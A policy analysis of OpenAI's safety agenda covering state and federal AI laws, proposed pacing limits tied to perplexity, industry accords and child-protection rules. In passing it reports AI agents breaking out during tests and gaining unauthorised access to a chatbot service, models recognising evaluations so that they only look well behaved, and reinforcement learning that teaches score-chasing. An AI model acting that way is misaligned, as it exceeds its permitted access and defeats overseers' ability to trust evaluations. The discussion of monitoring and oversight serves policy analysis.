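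For now, differences between state laws place a fairly small burden on frontier developers. Suppose a company realizes on March 1, 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred. It must tell New York and Illinois by March 4 and California by March 16. All three states require roughly the same facts, so the company can send them all the same report on March 4. A company that follows the strictest rule on each point will mostly comply everywhere. The burden on start-ups is even smaller, since the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

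The problem could grow, though. New York's financial regulator may add reporting and publication duties. The state technology department must recommend updates to the main definitions in California's law every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Massachusetts is considering a frontier AI law that would require audits. If each state defined a frontier model or a qualified auditor differently, one report would no longer satisfy them all, and the case for a single standard would be much stronger than it is today.

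The main argument against preemption is Khan's warning about timing in the review for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's wording does not remove the problem, because a federal framework could count as "in place" when Congress passes it or only when it actually works. If passage is enough, the state duties would be gone during the years before the framework works, when the new federal duties might exist mostly on paper.

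States can also correct mistakes sooner. Within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. If federal law had already overridden SB 53, OpenAI would have had to ask Congress, which seldom passes technology laws.

The three state laws already contain a safer way to avoid duplication. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is roughly as strict or stricter, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also required equivalent independent audits. Each state's duty stays until an adequate federal duty exists, and it returns if the federal rule becomes too weak. Congress could build the same safeguard into preemption by delaying it until CAISI is testing models and the first federal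 audits are complete, which would still give OpenAI its single standard, but a few years later.

Mowshowitz likes the basic trade of federal safety rules for preemption of state laws, "if details are good". In July 2025 the Senate rejected preemption without such rules, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote suggests that senators of both parties will want something substantial in return before they take this power away from their states, though it doesn't show that all 99 oppose every kind of preemption.

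### OpenAI's record since 2024

Since at least 2024, OpenAI has wanted federal law to replace state safety laws, but the amount of regulation it will accept in return has changed.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of large models liable for some harms. In the company's letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the country needed a clear federal framework instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to propose a different approach.

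By March 2025, OpenAI's Lehane had suggested that companies could voluntarily let the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, review their models in return for liability protections, including preemption of state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Companies would have been exempt from state rules without having to follow federal ones. State legislators had 741 AI bills pending at the time, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the R Street Institute, a think tank.

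Press accounts differ on when OpenAI opposed SB 53, but it cannot have been in 2024, because Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. The best evidence of OpenAI's position is *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom dated August 11, 2025. Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the code, so it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything new.

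Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* discussed the letter as part of the fight over SB 53, and Newsom's office surely read it that way. OpenAI was trying to avoid most of the bill's effect, though the letter fell short of formal opposition. Anthropic supported the bill. *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists trade groups as the bill's opponents. California did not accept Lehane's proposal. Under the final law, a federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents, and a company must meet that rule, not merely sign an agreement.

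Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Lehane then wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on the bill, told Fortune (2025) that this claim was deeply at odds with his experience. He also accused OpenAI of intimidating Encode by sending it a subpoena for documents. Encode refused to hand any over and said that Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, did not fund the group.

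Calvin's view had softened a little by May 2026. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, because the bill's audit requirements went beyond anything in California or New York. In nine months, OpenAI had gone from asking for an exemption to backing a stricter law before it passed.

### The call for mandatory rules

OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. Start-ups and researchers far from the frontier would be exempt, and Lehane did not want the rules to become a way to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

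The most notable change was in his attitude to the states. In July he had warned them against "policy creep" and urged them to stick to a few core elements. In September he wrote that harmonization did not mean freezing requirements, and that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed the California bills SB 813, AB 1405 and AB 1864, as well as SB 1119 on chatbots and children.

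Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, though he did not say which. The company was supporting them now, he wrote, "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had just concluded that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and its agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. But the company also needed to repair its reputation after the break-in at Hugging Face, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

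The endorsements also came late. The legislature had passed the bills by August 31, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor. Newsom signed SB 813 on the day the essay appeared, according to a Mondaq summary by the law firm WilmerHale. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates two of the signatures to the day before. In Illinois, by contrast, OpenAI had backed audits while legislators could still remove them.

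All four bills became law. SB 813 directs a state agency to write rules for independent organizations that verify whether AI systems meet laws and standards. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer such assessments at the federal level but that California could lead while Congress did nothing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting a covered audit in California, meet rules on independence and transparency, and keep their records for at least ten years. Illinois will require its first audits a year earlier, so the first auditors of frontier companies may start work before California's standards apply.

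Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30. The law requires companies that make genetic material to verify their customers' identities and check the sequences they order, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA, must follow federal screening standards too. This safeguard is useful whatever Congress does about AI models, because a person with dangerous instructions would still need the material.

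Stanciuc is skeptical of the September essay, observing that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI does want a particular kind, with national rules, a federal tester that cannot block a release, and no stricter state laws on the same risks. Rival frontier developers would bear the same costs, so the rules would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But OpenAI also endorsed four more state bills, which a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

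### Congress and the president

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law when OpenAI began its campaign after the November elections. The best-known proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, it sets an end date for preemption, which would give Congress a reason to revisit the law if the federal system was not working. In July, Lehane called the draft a productive step forward and said many of its provisions were worthy of support, but he did not endorse it as a whole.

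Some senators would go further than OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and developers that did not take part could not release theirs. In his September essay, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not name a bill, so it is unclear how strict a law the company would accept to get a deal.

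President Trump wants to limit state regulation, but he has shown little interest in mandatory federal rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal to preempt many of them. He needs Congress or the courts because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. His June 2026 order made federal testing voluntary. In late September, leading AI executives met him in Washington and endorsed favoring self-regulation over government oversight, according to the WilmerHale summary. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules less than three weeks earlier.

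The midterm elections make OpenAI's trade harder to get quickly, though perhaps easier later. Democrats will control both chambers from January and could negotiate from a stronger position then, so they have little reason to give up state laws in the last weeks of the old Congress. But they will need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A compromise would probably have to combine the preemption Trump wants with safety duties that Democrats consider strong enough, which is roughly what OpenAI has proposed. If the two sides cannot agree, the states will keep writing the rules.

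Any federal bill still pending when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect two days earlier, on January 1.

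## What should AI companies and countries agree on together?

In June, OpenAI wanted governments to agree on common safety standards, with the United States in the lead. By the end of November, it also wanted AI companies to agree on limits on how capable their models may become. It has not explained who would enforce those limits.

### Standards led by the United States

Besides American leadership on standards, OpenAI's agenda mentions international governance bodies as an idea for later, along with incident reporting and playbooks for containing dangerous models. It does not specify what powers such a body would have. A body that only passes on incident reports would need few resources, while one that could halt a training run in the United States would need a treaty. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed the stronger kind, modeled on the International Atomic Energy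 Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems. With its backing, the leading developers could also agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

Altman repeated the nuclear comparison at a summit in India in February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June, a few days after the agenda came out, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an international body that could slow AI development. But a body strong enough to stop any developer in the world would itself hold a great deal of power, and OpenAI opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments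 or individuals in *Built for broad benefit*. That may be one reason OpenAI talks more about standards than about an agency.

In September, OpenAI argued that making the standards international would prevent a patchwork of national rules and help countries that lack technical expertise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It said international standards would also help with a collective action problem, in which every developer might prefer that all be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. OpenAI wanted countries to agree on what counts as good evidence of safety and how rigorous the safeguards must be, for both open and closed models.

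American leadership is currently the weakest part of this plan. Lehane admitted in September that the United States must set credible standards at home to lead abroad. Congress has not done so and the president prefers voluntary measures, while the EU already has a binding law.

### The European code and the Commission's inquiry

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet those duties.

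OpenAI's claim to be the first US company to sign it is plausible, because the company announced its plan to sign before Anthropic and Google announced theirs. But Anthropic and Google also signed, and the agenda gives no date for OpenAI's signature.

OpenAI also helped shape the code it signed. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, cites a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying. They found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had influenced the code, and that the result was much weaker on copyright and discrimination. Nemitz also recalls that Altman once publicly threatened to stop operating in the EU if OpenAI could not meet the AI Act's requirements.

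The finding covers five companies together, so it does not show which changes OpenAI won. The agenda also mentions the code in connection with catastrophic risks, which do not include copyright or discrimination. Still, signing first is less impressive if OpenAI helped make the code easier to sign. OpenAI has also tried to get something in return for signing. In August 2025, Lehane asked California to accept the company's signature in place of the state's own rules.

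European regulators are still scrutinizing OpenAI despite the signature. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies have disclosed breakouts like the one at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had earlier asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

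The Commission has powers that CAISI lacks. The Next Web reported in August that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests like the ones that went wrong. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as the American state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their models and disclose incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

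### How OpenAI came to propose limits

The agenda does not address whether the development of more capable models should slow down. In the federal blueprint, OpenAI treated the pace of AI as a matter for democracies to decide. That is a respectable principle, but it gave the company no guidance on what to do in the meantime.

Opinion inside the companies was shifting. On July 28, Pachocki was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Willison, 2026). Pacing means deliberately holding back the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up.

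On September 9, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that developers should slow down if they could not otherwise meet a safety bar. Three days later, Altman backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for pacing. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said on September 14 that he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that OpenAI would not wait for one. The company was already writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly, he said, because its older safety framework had dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

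OpenAI later revealed that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

On November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. OpenAI's models had begun to solve one open mathematical problem after another, and he worried that something similar could happen in research on AI training as soon as 2027. He expected AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough for it to keep up.

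### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Developers then test it on text outside that collection. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the developers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

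Suppose the test text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product, 1/64, is the probability the model gave the whole text. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

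Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability of a correct token, and perplexity is e^L. The two models in the example have losses of about 1.04 and 0.69. Lower is better.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models over several years, measured on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that made the breakthroughs, and would be close to 2 in the range where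 he expects the next abilities.

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small steps matter more and more. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, their loss will fall more slowly and each small gain will reflect a larger increase in intelligence. He also thinks perplexity will remain useful longer than ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 largely solved the tests researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they had to write harder ones, but they could keep measuring loss.

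### An invented limit at 0.70

Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. If developers set the limit at a loss of 0.70, for example, a company would have to stop pretraining a new model when its loss fell to that figure. It could continue only after researchers had reached an agreed milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, often using other models, to catch bad intentions. He expects current alignment checks to get worse as models improve, and models to detect more often that they are being tested. Once developers had a better method, they could agree on a second limit, perhaps 0.65, with its own milestone.

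Unlike CAISI's test before release, this limit would apply while a company is still building a model, which is when the July break-in happened.

Choosing the number would be hard, though. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more bluntly. Developers might set a limit at 0.70 and find that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.72, or that nothing much happens until 0.66. This uncertainty is a reason to set the first limit cautiously, but it also means that no one can prove in advance that a particular limit is necessary, and companies that want to keep going will surely point that out.

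### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

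IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used to support this. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The original index, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
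| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o and score far higher. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

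Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan adds that if a limit kept companies from improving their pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Badly designed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase a high score by any means. Anthropic's recent measurements partly support this worry. Its automated tests found less misaligned behavior in larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. A limit on pretraining might push companies in the wrong direction, toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning. But Kaplan warns that the larger models are better at recognizing tests, so they may only look better behaved.

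He also expects companies to game the measure. This could be easy because perplexity depends on how a model splits text. In the example above, the first model gave the four-token text a probability of 1/64, for a perplexity of 2.8. If another company's software split the same text into six tokens and its model also gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The second model would seem much better, although it predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would still test on different texts, and a company near the limit could choose a text on which its model did badly.

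Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises similar concerns about comparing companies and thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters. According to OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became vastly more useful. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress. The graph shows rapid gains since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may track progress better in 2027 than it did in 2024.

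Perplexity does have an advantage over limits on computing power, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in American state laws. Companies keep learning to train better models with the same amount of computing, and perplexity would reflect improvements that a count of operations would miss. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

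The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone. He would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Judging from the table, a simple compromise would be to require a developer to stop when its model crosses either a loss limit or a capability limit. Both GPT-4.5 and o3 could have triggered that rule.

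Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit an input, the computing power a company spends on improving capabilities, rather than outputs. The limit would cover reinforcement learning, but the company could use the rest of its computing power for safety research and some other work. Because companies would try to relabel capabilities research as safety research, Westover and Sheffield would rather define capabilities work too broadly than too narrowly.

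### Who would enforce the limits?

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up Pachocki's proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

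The first principle goes further than Pachocki, who wanted to wait until monitoring improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so some limit would remain even after researchers had solved alignment. Perplexity is not much help in applying this principle, because it measures how well a model predicts a text, and a loss of 0.70 does not show how much smarter than people the model is. Altman acknowledged in a post on X that this was a high-level idea and that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

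The most important missing detail is enforcement. InfoCom observes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a similar complaint from Reuters that Pachocki's post does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Outsiders cannot currently check even the losses that OpenAI published.

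Amodei had published a more concrete plan a few hours earlier. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means his five elements for a law as a minimum and opposes broad preemption. OpenAI, by contrast, would accept a federal ceiling on state safety rules.

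A legally required waiting period would be easier to enforce than a perplexity limit, because a regulator could compare two dates in a company's records. It would also bind companies that disagreed with it. But 90 days may be far too short to solve a hard problem in monitoring, whereas OpenAI's limit would last until someone had solved it. A company could also spend the waiting period preparing its next training run.

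Tech Trenches, a critical blog, doubts that pauses like Anthropic's mean much when the company sets the original date, decides when to resume and is the only source for both. It still believes that Anthropic moved its schedule, because the company also reported a delay to investors in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI's September pause is even harder to check, because OpenAI disclosed it about two months later, in one sentence of a blog post. The outside researchers who began working at OpenAI in November could perhaps confirm a future pause.

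OpenAI may still propose making its limits law. Its campaign after the midterms was to call for mandatory "speed limits", and VandeHei and Allen expected it to lobby Congress harder for them. In September he had also wanted governments to set shared thresholds for when development should slow or stop. The November 30 post was a step back from those plans, since it asked for shared standards among developers and made no request to Congress.

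### The antitrust problem

Agreements among competitors can also break American antitrust law. If several carmakers agreed to delay a better engine, they could be in serious legal trouble, even if they sincerely thought the engine was dangerous. Courts might treat an agreement to delay better AI models the same way. Amodei therefore asked Washington in September for an antitrust waiver, so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. OpenAI also raised antitrust law with Congress that month, but Altman did not think the industry had to wait for an exemption before starting.

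He is right about much of the work, since a company can write safety cases, publish its losses or pause a training run without asking anyone. The legal risk begins when companies promise each other to hold back. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that laboratories could adopt individually, which is probably safer legally than a pact. But a company that stops at 0.70 on its own has no assurance that its rivals will stop too, and Altman and Brockman complained about this uncertainty when they described their September pause.

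The antitrust risk is real. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, has publicly described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat that locks out competitors through the cost of compliance, according to AI Central. A statute would avoid most of this risk, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with each other. This is a good argument for Amodei's route, and OpenAI could use it too.

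### The White House accord

The companies did sign one agreement together, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman, Amodei and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI met President Trump and signed it on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

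The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. AI Central counted 308 words in the accord and found no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework", but thought this was better than companies grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*).

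AI Central argues that the signers already did everything in the accord and had publicly asked for more. That is largely fair, but the accord has had some effect at OpenAI, which cited the agreement when giving four outside research organizations access to its models in November. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman sees perplexity as a subject for those talks. The accord does not require any company to slow down.

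### Paris, the United Nations and China

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the next agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signer could keep its promises and change very little. The most important governments, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

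The United Nations has no AI agreement to sign yet. Altman addressed the Security Council in September and called for an approach to AI that leads to a "new Renaissance of creativity and discovery", as VandeHei and Allen report. He also repeated his message that people must stay in control, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. His remarks did not commit OpenAI or any country to anything. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cannot compel countries to act, but on November 23 he asked them to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

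ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common objection that China would take the lead if America slowed down. It puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, adopt methods already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies released their models six months later, their Chinese rivals would have six months' less progress to learn from. Restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

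If this estimate is right, Congress could act without waiting for a treaty. The estimate supports doing so for Amodei's waiting periods more than for OpenAI's limits. A 90-day delay is much shorter than the American lead, but a limit that lasts until someone invents a better way to monitor AI could easily outlast that lead. The United States would then need an agreement with China or have to decide whether to drop the limit.

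## How would the agenda protect children and teenagers?

OpenAI wants the law to make AI companies find out which of their users are minors, protect those users by default and respond when a child is in danger. The agenda sets no deadlines, penalties or technical standards, but less than three months later OpenAI endorsed a California bill that does, SB 1119. The bill, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, turns most of OpenAI's requests into precise duties. It also lets families sue when a chatbot harms a child, a remedy the agenda does not mention.

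### How a company estimates a user's age

OpenAI's first request is for age assurance, which means estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. The other protections depend on it because a company cannot apply them to a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

In January, OpenAI began to introduce age prediction in ChatGPT, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder reports that the system analyzes behavior, such as when someone uses the account, along with how long the account has existed and the age the user gave at signup. If the system estimates that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT turns on its safeguards for teenagers. According to OpenAI's help page, predictions can change, so the system may move an adult who has been using the ordinary version into the teen version. Adults can switch back by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

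The system can miss teenagers or mistake adults for teenagers, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the system recognizes 90% of the teenagers but also flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10 teenagers and put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version, so a third of the accounts there would belong to adults. The company could catch more teenagers by acting on weaker evidence, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

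These numbers are invented, and the evidence on real error rates is poor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but complaints don't show how often this happens. They are even less useful for measuring the more dangerous error, because a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to complain. OpenAI launched an expanded teen version, ChatGPT for Teens, in August. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, supports the idea of a separate version for minors but asks for evidence that OpenAI's safety commitments work. Error rates for adults and teenagers would be an obvious place to start, and SB 1119 doesn't set a maximum for either.

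Users also give up some privacy with each method. Most users don't have to do anything for age prediction, but OpenAI has to analyze everyone's habits, including adults'. A selfie is a more direct check, and some of the adults in TechRadar's article did not want to give up that much privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

SB 1119 relies first on a different method, set out in an earlier California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. ChatGPT would receive a user's rough age without needing a photo of their face or passport. This is probably the best of the three methods for privacy, but it fails when a child borrows a parent's phone or someone enters the wrong age. If a company gets no usable signal, it must use an age determination made under another state law. It may also skip checking ages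 and treat all its users as children, though few companies will want to do so given the limits that follow.

### What changes for a teenager

The agenda calls for regular risk assessments that lead to safeguards "before harm occurs". Starting on July 1, 2027, SB 1119 requires a company to assess risks before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The company must consider physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must also describe its methods, explain its choice if it used only public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

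The rules on parental controls are much more specific than OpenAI's request for "accessible" ones. If a 15-year-old installs a chatbot in August 2027, it does not use earlier conversations in new ones and sends no push notifications. Each session can last at most an hour, with a daily limit of two hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and the parent can also block the chatbot.

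OpenAI cares most about the memory setting. A company may leave memory on by default for users aged 16 or 17 if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that keep the chatbot from returning to risky topics. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, argues in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and detect worrying patterns. That is plausible, but a chatbot with memory can also build on months of unhealthy conversation, and O'Leary offers no evidence on which effect is larger.

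The law spells out the agenda's "safeguards against manipulative, or deceptive interactions" in a long list. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or telling the child to hide their use from parents. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT already prohibit it from engaging in romance with minors, encouraging emotional dependence, or claiming to be human. Some items in the law will be hard to enforce. For example, it forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but reasonable people will disagree about how much praise a 14-year-old's first short story deserves.

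When a child seems to be in danger, OpenAI wants companies to offer help in the chat, refer the child to services such as the 988 crisis line, and notify parents "when appropriate". Under SB 1119, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify the parent, give the child an easy way to connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can notify the parent only if the accounts are linked and the message would not put the child at risk of serious harm. A company could therefore comply by always choosing the crisis line, and would have to notify a parent, if practicable, only after learning that a child had died or engaged in serious self-harm.

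There are good reasons not to notify parents automatically. Some children are in danger because of their parents, and others may stop confiding in anyone if they expect their parents to hear about every dark remark. The law therefore requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may receive a message.

The agenda asks for restrictions on targeted ads to minors and on the sale of their data. SB 1119 bans the sale of children's data from chatbots. It also bans ads based on a child's activity across other companies' services, or on personal information from the child's chats. Ads that fit the current session are still legal, so a boy who asks about running shoes may see an ad for them. The company must label it as an ad and may not use his interest to build a profile of him.

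### Abuse material made with AI

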